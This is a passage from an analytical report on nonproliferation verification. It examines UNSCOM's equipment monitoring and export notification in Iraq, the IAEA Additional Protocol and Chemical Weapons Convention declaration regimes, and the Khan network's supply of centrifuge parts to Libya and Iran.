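Continuity of knowledge was also easily lost. In late October 1997 Iraq announced that it would no longer admit American inspectors, and monitoring stopped until 22 November. According to UNSCOM's report of April 1998, the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1998), Iraqi staff moved significant pieces of equipment out of the cameras' view during the interruption, and someone tampered with the cameras. When UNSCOM asked where the equipment had gone, Iraq replied that UNSCOM did not need to know. Inspectors later found no direct evidence that anyone had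 used the equipment for a forbidden purpose, but they could no longer rely on a recording to rule it out.

### Two notices for every shipment

A register of equipment soon goes out of date if a country can import more. UNSCOM therefore planned for inspectors to concentrate on technologies that Iraqi engineers had already mastered when working inside Iraq, and on what Iraq still had to buy when working at the border. The Security Council approved the border part of the plan in March 1996 through *Resolution 1051 (1996)*. The detailed rules are in the United Nations' *Letter dated 7 December 1995*.

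If an Iraqi vaccine plant wanted to buy a fermenter abroad, Iraq would submit a form at the monitoring centre in Baghdad, describing the fermenter and giving the supplier, the end-user and the expected shipping date. The centre would forward the form to a joint UNSCOM and IAEA unit in New York, which would give the transaction a number. Iraq then had to pass that number to the supplier and make sure the supplier understood the rules.

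The supplier's government would also send the joint unit its own form before the fermenter left. Staff in New York could compare the two accounts and tell the inspectors to expect a delivery. Copies of the contract and shipping papers had to travel with the fermenter from the border to the vaccine plant. Inspectors would look for it there, tag it and add it to the site's file. They could also search border crossings, warehouses or anywhere else they thought an unreported item might be.

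If inspectors found a listed item that Iraq had not reported, they would presume that Iraq had bought it for a forbidden purpose, and it would be subject to disposal. Inspectors therefore did not have to prove its intended use. The joint unit could also add up orders from different suppliers. If Iraq was buying more of an item than its civilian industry needed, the unit would ask it to stop and then recommend that all governments make no new commitments to supply the item. Adding up orders this way should have caught the purchases of growth media.

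The mechanism added an independent body that received reports from both buyer and seller and could inspect the delivery, which an exporting government may have no right to do. It did not license exports. Each government kept its own controls, and while the embargo on Iraq lasted, a Security Council committee still had to approve requests to sell it listed goods.

In roughly the six months to April 1998, the joint unit received notice of some 50 transactions, most of them under the programme that let Iraq sell oil to pay for humanitarian supplies. Governments generally cooperated, although some did not understand which goods they had to report. Even at this volume, UNSCOM said it would need significantly more resources to follow the procedures in full. Iraq was then one of the most heavily embargoed countries in the world, and an ordinary industrial economy would have produced far more notices.

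The mechanism worked best if at least one of the two parties was honest. A false statement by Iraq would conflict with the supplier's form, and an unreported import would show up in the supplier's notice. If both sides hid the sale, the UN in New York would receive no report of it. The drafters knew this. They also knew that a supplier could name a third country as the destination and let someone redirect the goods on the way, so they asked transit countries to report any such change they heard about.

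### The gyroscopes intercepted in Jordan

In November 1995, four months before the Security Council adopted resolution 1051, Jordanian customs officers seized a shipment bound for Iraq after Israel tipped off UNSCOM. The crates held gyroscopes and other guidance parts for long-range missiles. *New Claims About Russian Gyroscope Sale to Iraq* (Disarmament Diplomacy, 1998) reports that the parts came from Soviet submarine missiles that Russia was dismantling under an arms control treaty.

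Iraq denied trying to buy the parts but acknowledged that some were already in the country. In December, Iraqi divers working under UNSCOM's direction recovered more than 200 from a canal near Baghdad. The size of the deal is uncertain. Early reports mentioned 115 gyroscopes seized in Jordan, a later account put the shipment at nearly 240, and Orlov (1998), in *New Details of “The Gyroscope Deal” Investigation*, traced more than 800 missile components to a site in Sergiev Posad, near Moscow.

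Gyroscopes were a good item to control because, as UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, told Middle East Quarterly, they were a bottleneck for Iraq's production of missiles with a range above 150 km. The monitors at declared missile plants did not discover the purchase, since neither the seller nor the buyer intended to report it and the parts were not at a declared site. Customs officers with a tip could intercept the parts without knowing where in Iraq they were going.

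The system inside Iraq still helped once people knew about the shipment. UNSCOM could demand an explanation, search for the parts that had got through and compare Iraq's answers with its missile declarations. Iraq had submitted a new declaration of more than 2,500 pages on 16 November, a few days after the seizure, and had called it final without mentioning the purchase in it.

### The aluminium tubes

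UNSCOM and the IAEA withdrew their inspectors on 16 December 1998, hours before American and British air strikes. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM a year later with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), but Iraq did not admit inspectors again until November 2002. In the meantime, other governments had to interpret Iraq's purchases without on-site inspections.

In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, 81 mm in diameter, and a shipment of them was intercepted in Jordan. The Central Intelligence Agency thought Iraq wanted them for centrifuge rotors, and the US government presented them as a leading sign that Iraq had revived its nuclear programme. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy disagreed. They thought the walls were too thick for a good rotor and that the dimensions matched a type of artillery rocket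 Iraq already made.

No one could tell from the alloy and diameter what the tubes were for, and sellers of such tubes could not be expected to know what an Iraqi customer would do with them. But once the inspectors returned, they could visit the rocket factory, examine tubes from earlier purchases and interview the engineers. They also obtained design documents, procurement records and minutes of the committees that had worked on the rocket.

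The documents helped explain why Iraq wanted such precise tubes for a cheap rocket, which had seemed suspicious. Iraqi engineers had copied the original dimensions from a few imported rockets and later tightened the tolerances to try to fix a project that kept failing. In March 2003 the IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq intended the tubes for anything but rockets. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, came to much the same conclusion in 2004.

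Of the three cases, this one best supports inspection at the place of use. A part with two plausible uses was much easier to interpret when inspectors could see the machines, paperwork and unfinished products around it. Counting the tubes would not have been enough, because the right number in the declared factory would have been compatible with either explanation. Iraq's explanation also did not make the purchase lawful, since the IAEA noted that resolution 687 prohibited the attempt to acquire such tubes, whatever their purpose.

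### Tagged equipment in foreign scrapyards

The inspectors withdrew again in March 2003, just before the invasion. Their tags stayed on the equipment, but nobody was left to guard or check it. UN News' *90 Iraqi dual-use sites looted or razed* (2005) reports UNMOVIC's estimate that looters or demolition crews had emptied or razed about 90 of 353 sites with dual-use equipment and materials. UNMOVIC based the estimate on satellite images because it could not return.

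In April, the IAEA (2004) reported that entire buildings had disappeared from sites it used to monitor, and that large quantities of scrap, some of it contaminated, had left the country. In October, the IAEA (2004) reported that the missing buildings had housed equipment including flow-forming machines, milling machines and electron-beam welders. High-strength aluminium had also disappeared from open storage areas. Iraq was still required to report changes at these sites, but according to RFE/RL, the IAEA had received no such reports since March 2003 from either the occupation authorities or the interim government that succeeded them.

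Some Iraqi equipment turned up in scrapyards abroad. IAEA investigators photographed a scrapyard in Rotterdam, and UNMOVIC's experts recognised missile engines in the pictures, the Arms Control Association reports. They examined one engine and found from its serial number that UN inspectors had once tagged it, according to Fox News. In Jordanian scrapyards, UN experts found 20 engines of the same type and some processing equipment that still carried UN tags. They also saw a large amount of untagged equipment in very good condition, HeraldNet reports.

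The register let the experts identify an engine thousands of kilometres from its last recorded location. But the tag could not be used to track the engine's movements, so UNMOVIC learned that it had left Iraq only after someone found it in a scrapyard. By then, up to a thousand tonnes of scrap metal were leaving Iraq every day. The engines had probably gone with the rest of the looted metal rather than to a missile programme. For most of the missing machine tools, the inspectors could not tell whether a scrap dealer had melted them down or a buyer had put them back into use.

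UNMOVIC's spokesman complained that the commission's knowledge of Iraq's capabilities was declining as looters dismantled the sites. The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate in 2007, and the commission closed in February 2008 (NTI, *Iraq Missile Chronology*, 2008).

### Access, sanctions and intelligence

The Iraq Survey Group found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons, and concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear weapons programme after 1991. This suggests that the controls as a whole were effective, but does not show how much equipment monitoring contributed. Inspectors had also destroyed much of the old programme, the embargo limited what Iraq could buy, and Iraq's leaders wanted the embargo to end. They left the programme dormant even during the four years when no inspectors were there to check the tagged equipment.

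Iraq had accepted the inspections after losing a war. The Security Council's resolutions were binding and entitled inspectors to access any site, document or person they considered necessary, but Iraq blocked teams, withheld documents and moved equipment. The Council could respond by keeping the embargo, because resolution 687 linked the lifting of restrictions on Iraqi exports to disarmament. Several governments also threatened force, and the United States and Britain used it in 1998.

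The inspectors also relied on equipment and information from other governments. UNSCOM spent $20 million to $25 million a year in cash, and estimated that contributions in kind covered two thirds of its total costs. That implies a total of perhaps $60 million to $75 million a year for one country. Germany supplied the helicopters, and UNSCOM said its system would not work without them. Governments also supplied tips and records of past sales, but in 1998 UNSCOM complained that some states, including Security Council members, had for years failed to hand over supplier information that it knew they had.

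Dependence on intelligence also damaged trust in the inspectors. In early 1999, newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's operations to spy on Iraq. Soon afterwards, Amorim's panel recommended that intelligence should flow only from governments to inspectors, and it thought better protection of secrets would encourage governments to share more. Fear of espionage is a legitimate reason for a state to resist broad access, but a state can also use it as an excuse when it has something to hide.

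Few governments would voluntarily accept the whole arrangement, which would let foreign inspectors enter military bases and ministries, fly over the country and learn what its industry buys, indefinitely. South Africa did let the IAEA go almost anywhere in 1993, but it had already dismantled its nuclear weapons and wanted other countries to believe it. The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's members negotiated in response to the discoveries in Iraq, gives inspectors much narrower rights.

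Another state would more easily accept a rule that buyer and seller must both report a shipment, since the rule does not require letting inspectors travel freely. Supplier governments could make it a condition of sale. But such a system would have missed the gyroscopes unless someone outside it had provided a tip and a customs service had been willing to open the crates.

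## Wider declarations: the Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Additional Protocol and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which both date from 1997, are milder versions of the regime the Security Council imposed on Iraq after the Gulf War. The Protocol gives IAEA inspectors some access to places with no declared nuclear material, and requires states to report some exports of nuclear equipment. Under the Convention, exporting and importing states both declare their trade in certain chemicals. Well over a hundred governments have voluntarily accepted each regime, so the rules are a fair guide to how far ordinary states will let others check that their declarations are complete.

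### Workshops and exports

NTI's *Understanding IAEA Safeguards* explains that the IAEA adopted its model protocol after Iraq's hidden programme, South Africa's secret one and North Korea's refusal to cooperate had shown that it needed more tools. Thirteen EU countries signed their version in 1998, and the full text is in the EU's *Additional Protocol* (1999). Each state must describe every building on its nuclear sites and provide a map. It must also declare its uranium mines, its ten-year fuel-cycle plans, and any government-backed fuel-cycle research, even if no nuclear material is involved.

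Article 2 also requires the state to describe the "scale of operations" at every location that carries out one of 15 activities listed in Annex I. These include making centrifuge rotor tubes or assembling centrifuges, and making electromagnetic isotope separators, such as Iraq's calutrons. The rule applies to private workshops as well as government ones.

However, Annex I covers few centrifuge parts, so a state does not have to declare a workshop that makes only bearings or bellows. It must declare workshops that make rotor tubes, but need not list serial numbers, stocks or customers. The state updates this information by 15 May each year for the previous calendar year, so a workshop that opened in January 2025 might not appear in a declaration until May 2026.

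Annex II lists the equipment and non-nuclear materials whose export a state must report, and it largely follows the suppliers' trigger list as it stood in the mid-1990s. For each export, the state tells the IAEA what it sent, how much, when, and where the buyer intends to use it. Reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter, so the IAEA might not learn until late May about rotor tubes exported on 1 January.

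The importing state reports nothing unless the IAEA asks it to confirm a particular shipment, and then it has 60 days to reply. This is weaker than the Iraqi system, in which buyer and seller both gave notice before delivery. The EU text also covers only exports out of the Community, so a rotor tube sent from the Netherlands to Germany does not count as an export.

### The dual-use list of 1992

The bigger gap is that the IAEA's members left the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 1992 dual-use list out of Annex II, so a state can approve the sale of a flow-forming machine without telling the IAEA.

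The table shows how the lists treat the main parts of a centrifuge and the materials and machines for making them.

| Item | Must the state declare who makes it? | Must the state report its export to the IAEA? | Is it on the dual-use list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished rotor tubes | Yes | Yes | No, on the trigger list |
| Bellows and bearings designed for centrifuges | No | Yes | No, on the trigger list |
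| Frequency converters designed for centrifuges | No | Yes | No, on the trigger list |
| Other high-performance frequency converters | No | No | Yes, above the technical limits |
| Maraging steel, high-strength aluminium, carbon fibre | No | No | Yes, above the technical limits |
| Flow-forming machines | No | No | Yes, above the technical limits |

A state that wants to hide an enrichment programme would do better to import the materials and machines in the last two rows and make rotor tubes itself than to import finished tubes. Failing to declare the workshop would breach its protocol, but the IAEA would have no export report to alert it.

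One reason to leave these goods out is that ordinary factories buy them constantly, so most reports would concern innocent sales. Another is that exporters worry about revealing their customers. But governments could have chosen a narrower requirement, such as telling the IAEA about refused licences. The protocol gives the IAEA no right to see these refusals, although the suppliers already share them among themselves.

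The Board of Governors can amend both annexes on the advice of a working group of experts, and any change takes effect four months later. States would not have to renegotiate their protocols to add flow-forming machines, but it would be difficult to get enough governments to agree to the change.

### Complementary access

The protocol also allows visits called complementary access. The IAEA may not use them to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically", so inspectors do not visit every rotor workshop each year. They must give written notice, normally at least 24 hours ahead, stating their reasons and what they plan to do. Their rights depend on the location.

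Inspectors have the strongest rights at a nuclear site, where they may ask to see any building, without a specific suspicion, to check that it contains no undeclared nuclear material or activities. If they are already there for an inspection, the notice period falls to two hours, or less in exceptional circumstances. At Tuwaitha, these rights would have allowed inspectors who had come to count reactor fuel to look inside the neighbouring buildings where Iraq was developing calutrons. However, the state helps to draw the site's boundary, and Iraq's main plants at Tarmiya and Rashdiya were far from any declared reactor.

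Inspectors can visit a declared rotor workshop, or a place where a state has confirmed that imported equipment is in use, only to resolve a question or inconsistency. Suppose a supplier government reports sending 600 rotor tubes to a company whose own government has declared no centrifuge work. The IAEA could ask the importing state to confirm and explain the shipment. If the explanation did not resolve the inconsistency, inspectors could visit, look around, take samples and read the production and shipping records. The records may be the most useful evidence, since inspectors can seldom tell from the workshop floor how many tubes have already left.

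Inspectors can also request access to any other location in the country, but at first only to take environmental samples. They may look around and use radiation detectors only if the samples do not settle the question. A state that says it cannot provide access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means, so inspectors who asked to see a warehouse might instead take samples from the yard next to it.

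The IAEA normally gives the state a chance to explain before requesting access, unless a delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state can also ask for managed access, in which the operator hides sensitive designs or restricts the route, as long as inspectors can still rule out undeclared nuclear work.

A day's warning matters much more for components than for nuclear material. A few people with a lorry could clear a room of bearings overnight, but would find it much harder to remove every trace of uranium from a hall where centrifuges had been running.

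### What a swipe can reveal

Environmental sampling uses those traces. Enrichment equipment leaks tiny amounts of uranium gas, which reacts with moisture in the air and settles as particles too small to see. An inspector wipes a wall, a pipe or a window ledge with a clean cloth and seals the cloth in a bag. A laboratory then finds the uranium particles and measures their isotopes with a mass spectrometer, which separates atoms by mass.

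Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235. If a plant declares that it enriches uranium to 4 per cent, but a cloth wiped inside it picks up particles enriched to 20 per cent, the declaration does not explain them. An operator who carefully falsified the accounts may still have left such particles on a ventilation duct. Samples from Iran raised questions of this kind in 2003.

The result does not prove where or when the enrichment took place. Particles can arrive on second-hand machinery or on shoes, and they are little guide to the total amount of material. Laboratories are working to measure the age of single particles, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). This could help show whether uranium predates a declared plant. The IAEA also sends samples to a network of laboratories in several countries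 and tests the quality of their results, which makes it harder for a state to dismiss a finding as one laboratory's mistake.

Sampling is seriously limited as a way to control components, because a workshop that shapes new steel into rotor tubes never handles uranium. Inspectors could wipe every surface there and find none. Sampling works best after someone has installed the parts and introduced gas, and by then the programme has already solved most of its supply problems.

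The protocol also provides for sampling air, water, soil or vegetation over a wide area to look for undeclared facilities whose location is unknown. The IAEA may not request access for this sampling until its board has approved the method and the procedures.

### How far the protocol reaches

According to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive agreements also had protocols in 2024. El Balad's *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, an Egyptian news report on the agency's statement for 2025, gives 138 states with protocols. For 75 of those states, as in 2024, the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material had remained in peaceful activities. For the other 63, it could conclude this only about declared material.

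That leaves 44 states with a comprehensive agreement but no protocol in force. Many have little or no nuclear industry, but the 44 include Brazil, which enriches uranium. Iran signed a protocol in 2003 but still ignores calls to implement it, according to a four-power statement in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). Accepting a protocol is voluntary, so the states that the IAEA would most like to examine can decline.

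A broad conclusion means that analysts have compared the state's declarations with everything else they know and found no sign of undeclared work, not that inspectors have searched the country. To decide where to look, analysts set out the possible paths to a bomb and estimate how long the state would need for each. For the secret parts of a path, they assume a model plant with standard processing times and consider what equipment, industry and knowledge the state would need to build one. The IAEA puts more effort into shorter paths, especially those that could take two years or less, and into paths that involve more sensitive material.

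For the undeclared steps, the analysts combine complementary access with work at headquarters, where they study satellite images, trade information and open publications. Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) reports that the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images in 2025. Images can show a new hall or a suspiciously large power supply, but not which crates have gone inside. Trade information is probably more valuable for tracking components, and the missing dual-use reports would have helped here.

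By mid-2025 the IAEA had applied its revised method to 45 of the states with broad conclusions. Almost all could expect the same number of field visits as before, or fewer. The agency had to stay within its existing resources, and concentrating on the most dangerous paths is sensible. But inspectors also have fewer chances to find evidence against a state with a good record, so the broad conclusion depends increasingly on whether analysts receive the right information.

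### The three schedules of chemicals

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on a few materials. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in April 1997, have a harder task in this respect, because many poisons are made from chemicals that industry uses by the thousand tonnes. The convention therefore forbids any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, listed or not, and uses three lists, called schedules, to decide what states must declare.

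Schedule 1 contains warfare agents such as sarin and mustard gas, and some of their immediate precursors. They have few or no peaceful uses, and states may keep only small amounts for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment. Schedule 2 contains chemicals that have some commercial uses but pose a significant risk. One is thiodiglycol, which is used in inks and dyes but is one chemical step from mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities, including phosgene, which is used to make plastics and killed thousands of soldiers in the First World War.

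The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the inspections, receives yearly declarations of plants that exceed certain quantities. Under Schedule 2, the limits are 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical, and they cover production, processing and consumption. According to the UK Government's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the OPCW may inspect a site only above ten times these amounts. A factory that uses 5 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year must therefore be declared, but this amount does not make it subject to routine inspection. Under Schedule 3, plants must be declared if they produce more than 30 tonnes, and inspections begin above 200 tonnes.

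The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice of an inspection at a Schedule 2 plant and at least 120 hours at a Schedule 3 plant. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its production records with the declaration and may take samples. They also look for signs that anyone has made a Schedule 1 chemical there. The convention extends routine inspection to some plants that make organic chemicals not on any schedule, because their equipment could often make scheduled chemicals.

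Inspectors can check fairly well whether these declarations are correct, but misuse between visits is a serious problem. A plant that makes pesticide in batches can clean its vessels and make something else the following month. The chemicals also go into ordinary products, so inspectors can't return a year later and count them as they could fuel rods. Routine inspections cover declared plants, not traders' warehouses or secret laboratories.

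### When exporter and importer disagree

The convention's main routine check on undeclared supply is to compare states' trade figures. Each year, every state sends the OPCW its total imports and exports of each Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemical, broken down by partner country. If country A declares an export of 80 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride to country B, B should declare an import of about 80 tonnes from A.

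The figures usually do not match. The Stimson Center's *Transfer Discrepancies in CWC Scheduled Chemicals Trade Flows* (2022) gives the OPCW's numbers for the 2019 declarations, which contained 1,603 transfers. Of the 817 transfers above the reporting thresholds, 581 (71 per cent) showed a discrepancy. These involved 92 states, and the rates for earlier years were similar. A transfer counts as a discrepancy if the two declarations differ by more than the threshold for that chemical, which is 30 tonnes for Schedule 3, or if one side declares a transfer above the threshold and the other declares nothing.

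Most of the known causes of mismatches between states' trade declarations are mundane. The OPCW reviewed the explanations that states had given for 2015 and mainly blamed differences in how governments applied the reporting rules and collected their data, according to its *Survey on the Implementation of National Measures* (2017). Some governments ask companies for their figures, and others use customs records. A shipment may leave in December and arrive in January, so the two states report it under different years. A state that imports 29 tonnes declares nothing, while an exporter with several customers must declare its side of the same trade.

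Mixtures cause larger errors. Under the OPCW's guidelines, states count a Schedule 3 chemical in a mixture if it makes up at least 30 per cent of the mixture. In a 2003 rule, however, the U.S. Government told companies to count it only if it makes up at least 80 per cent. If an American firm exported 100 tonnes of a mixture that was half triethanolamine, a Schedule 3 chemical used in detergents and cosmetics, the United States would count none of it. An importing state that followed the guidelines would declare 50 tonnes. The two states' figures would differ by 50 tonnes even though both governments had applied their own rules correctly.

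Customs codes were another problem because, before 2017, phosgene, phosphorus trichloride and five other scheduled chemicals shared one international code, so an official could not tell them apart by code alone. The World Customs Organization then introduced more specific codes for the 33 most traded scheduled chemicals. The new codes should help, but countries adopted them at different times, and many of the less common chemicals still share a code with other goods.

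When figures disagree, OPCW staff ask the governments concerned to find out why. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) contains guidance on resolving discrepancies, and separate OPCW guidance (2022) helps states identify the cause and includes a reply form. The staff can keep asking, but a mismatch does not entitle them to search a port or audit a trading company. They also have little information to trace, since the United States, for instance, sends only national totals and withholds company names.

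Suppose a front company in country B diverts 40 tonnes of phosphorus trichloride and keeps the import out of B's records. The OPCW would see a 40-tonne gap between the exporter's and importer's declarations, but a customs clerk typing the wrong code could produce the same gap. The OPCW would receive the figures only after the end of the year, along with several hundred other discrepancies. Comparing declarations could still be useful if an intelligence agency had already named the company or if the same gap appeared every year. It is a very poor general alarm because it flags about seven in ten of the larger transfers.

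The joint unit for Iraq handled this better by comparing notices shipment by shipment, before delivery. That approach would be expensive for the world's chemical trade, but states could use it for significant quantities of a few Schedule 2 chemicals. Without such a change, agreeing on common rules for mixtures and shipping dates would probably help more than sending more letters about old discrepancies.

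### Challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspectors into undeclared sites through challenge inspections, which WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) lists among the OPCW's tasks. Any member state may ask the OPCW to inspect any location in another member state, and the accused state may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has 12 hours to stop a request it considers frivolous or abusive, which requires a three-quarters majority.

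On paper, a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is stronger than complementary access under the protocol, since inspectors do not have to start with samples and the location need not be connected with any declaration. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country. But it can then negotiate the boundary of the site, take up to 108 hours (four and a half days) from the team's arrival to let the inspectors inside, and shield sensitive equipment. That is plenty of time to remove drums or dismantle a small production line, although inspectors can watch the exits during the wait and may still find chemical residues.

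No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. Even when serious doubts arose about whether Syria's 2013 declaration was complete, no government requested one. The OPCW instead sent a special team to question Syrian officials.

Governments are understandably reluctant to ask for an inspection, because doing so publicly accuses another state and may require them to reveal how they learned about the site. If inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the evidence has gone, the accused state can claim that they have cleared it. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. Defenders of the procedure argue that the threat of inspection alone may deter cheating, which is possible but very hard to test. After almost three decades without a request, a state planning a secret plant might reasonably discount the risk.

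Complementary access avoids part of this problem because the IAEA's own staff request it, often without accusing anyone. Inspectors can ask to see a building next to a reactor as part of their normal work. They still need outside information to identify a workshop in another town, and the protocol gives them less access there. An inspectorate needs both the right to enter and a request procedure that people are willing to use.

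| | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| What the state declares | Buildings on nuclear sites, fuel-cycle research, mines, and the scale of 15 activities such as making rotor tubes | Plants that handle scheduled chemicals above set quantities, and some other chemical plants |
| Who reports a transfer | The exporting state, every quarter, for Annex II items. The importing state confirms only if the IAEA asks. Neither has to report dual-use goods outside Annex II | Both states, as yearly totals for each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical and partner country, above the thresholds |
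| What opens an undeclared site | An IAEA request to take environmental samples and resolve a question, normally with 24 hours' notice. The state may offer another location if it cannot provide access | A challenge inspection at the request of another member state, which no state is publicly known to have made |

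## The Khan network: components made in undeclared workshops

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, a European enrichment company, and took centrifuge designs home. He bought parts for Pakistan's enrichment plant discreetly, mostly from European engineers and traders. Later he used the same contacts to sell centrifuges to customers including Iran and Libya, which both had comprehensive safeguards agreements with the IAEA.

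According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (2008), Libya received two sample L-2 centrifuges, an advanced type, in September 2000. It then ordered 5,000 more and later doubled the order. It also wanted the pipework, vacuum equipment and motor drives for a complete plant. The know-how came from one source, and middlemen subcontracted the manufacturing. The IAEA names 13 countries where the middlemen found manufacturers or shippers, including Switzerland, Turkey, South Korea and South Africa.

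The middlemen split up the work, so no firm had to be able to make a whole centrifuge, and few saw enough of the design to recognise one. Some suppliers had dealt with Khan since the 1980s and probably knew what they were making. Others thought they were making parts for oil drilling or water treatment.

### The factory in Shah Alam

Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004) published a detailed account of one of these firms. Scomi Precision Engineering, or SCOPE, machined parts for cars and the oil industry in Shah Alam, near Kuala Lumpur, and had about 30 permanent staff. In 2001 Buhary Seyed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman based in Dubai, offered it an order for what he said were oil and gas components. American and British intelligence had told the police that he was a close associate of Khan. In April 2002, on Tahir's recommendation, the Swiss consultant Urs Tinner joined the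 factory to set up the machines and advise on production.

SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from a German-owned supplier in Singapore, in two grades that were not subject to export controls. Its staff machined 14 types of component and sent them to a trading company in Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003. The order was worth about 13 million ringgit, or roughly $3.4 million at the time.

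Tinner took back the drawings whenever the staff finished a component, and erased the copies on the factory's computer. He said he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took a hard disk and his personnel file. An inspector who arrived the next month would have found an ordinary machine shop.

The police concluded that SCOPE's managers had not known what the parts were for. This is plausible, even though the police relied heavily on Tahir's own statements and the prime minister's son had a stake in SCOPE's parent company (Taipei Times, 2008). When the police showed photographs of the parts to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, its specialists could not tell what machine the parts belonged to and said that such parts would fit many industrial or household devices.

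The police list nine types of part, about 25,400 pieces in total, that were later seized on their way to Libya. The casings, molecular pumps and crash rings each numbered 2,208, which suggests a batch for 2,208 machines. A single casing could belong to almost anything, but someone with the whole list could have asked what machine needed one of each.

### Why no inspector saw the parts

The aluminium went from Singapore to Shah Alam, and the finished parts went to Dubai and then onto a ship bound for Libya. Nobody along this route handled uranium, so there was no nuclear material to declare and no reason for an IAEA inspector to visit. Libya's declared programme consisted of a research reactor and a small critical assembly at Tajura, near Tripoli. Inspectors could have accounted for every gram of fuel there without learning about the order for parts. The first L-2 parts that inspectors examined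 in Libya, in January 2004, were still in unopened boxes, according to the IAEA's May 2004 report on Libya.

Malaysia had not signed an Additional Protocol at the time. Its police argued that the protocol would not have covered these parts because they did not make up a complete centrifuge. That is doubtful, since Annex II lists casings and molecular pumps designed for centrifuges among the exports that a state must report. But the Malaysian government could have reported the parts only if it had known what they were, and apparently even the exporter did not know.

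Libya never received the rotating parts, which are the hardest to make. The police said that SCOPE could not have produced them. Libya had also bought a precision workshop through the network in late 2001, to make centrifuge parts that it could not buy elsewhere. Tahir told the police that the workshop's machines came from Spain and Italy, and that Libyan technicians went to Spain twice to learn how to use a lathe. General-purpose machine tools like these would not appear in Annex II reports either.

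### The seizure of the BBC China's cargo

On 4 October 2003 the authorities searched a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto. They seized five containers that Tahir had sent from Dubai. The centrifuge parts inside were in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo, which supports the view that the factory regarded this as a normal order.

The seizure resulted from intelligence work. On 10 November, CIA and MI6 officers visited the head of Malaysia's Special Branch. They could already tell him about Khan, Tahir, the factory and the ship. Tinner told Swiss television in 2009 that he had tipped off American intelligence about the delivery. No public evidence suggests that information from an IAEA inspection helped anyone find the ship.

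One more container of L-2 parts on the BBC China escaped the intelligence operation's search and reached Libya in March 2004. The IAEA learned of it because Libya reported it. Tahir claimed that the ship also carried aluminium castings from a Turkish supplier to Libya, and that he had sent electrical equipment there through Dubai two weeks after the seizure without trouble.

Libya announced on 19 December 2003 that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme. The Arms Control Association reports that the American government said the seizure had contributed to that decision. Libya had been negotiating secretly with Britain and the United States since the spring, so the seizure did not start the talks, though it may have hurried the decision.

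Inspectors were much more useful once Libya opened its sites. They compared its account with the equipment, payment records and shipping papers, and interviewed members of the network. The unopened boxes supported Libya's statement that it had not assembled any of the L-2 parts. In 2007 members of the network told the IAEA about earlier dealings that Libya had left out of its account. Libya then acknowledged that one of its officials had met Khan as early as January 1984.

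The IAEA judged Libya's account of the L-2 order to be "consistent" with its own findings. It called Libya's account of the 1980s centrifuge work, for which few documents survived, only "not inconsistent", meaning it had no credible evidence against the account but too little information to confirm it.

### Enriched particles at Natanz and Kalaye Electric

In Iran, inspectors found physical evidence of the network themselves, although they needed outside information to know where to look. In August 2002, the media reported that Iran was building a secret nuclear facility at Natanz. When the IAEA's director general visited in February 2003, Iran declared a pilot enrichment plant there for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial one for more than 50,000. It said it had developed the centrifuges from published information and computer simulations, without testing them with uranium.

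The IAEA also asked about the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that published reports had linked to enrichment. Iran acknowledged that the workshop had made centrifuge components, but denied that anyone had used nuclear material there. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) states that Iran's safeguards agreement did not require it to declare a workshop that made only components. Iran initially refused to let inspectors visit, then let them see part of the premises in March and all of them in May, but it did not allow environmental sampling until August. By then there had been considerable building work, which the IAEA's August 2003 report warned could make the results less accurate.

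Samples from Natanz had already contradicted Iran's account. Inspectors had started wiping surfaces in the pilot plant before Iran introduced any uranium, as they normally do at a new plant to get a baseline for later samples. In June the IAEA told Iran that the samples contained particles of highly enriched uranium. Centrifuge experts who visited that month also recognised the centrifuges as an early European design. They judged that Iran could not have reached this stage without testing machines with uranium gas.

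In August Iran said that the few particles found at the declared plant must have arrived on imported centrifuge components. To explain them this way, it had to abandon its claim that the programme was home-grown and reveal an undeclared supply channel. It now told the IAEA that the programme had begun in 1985, that it had received centrifuge drawings from a foreign intermediary around 1987, and that it had bought components abroad.

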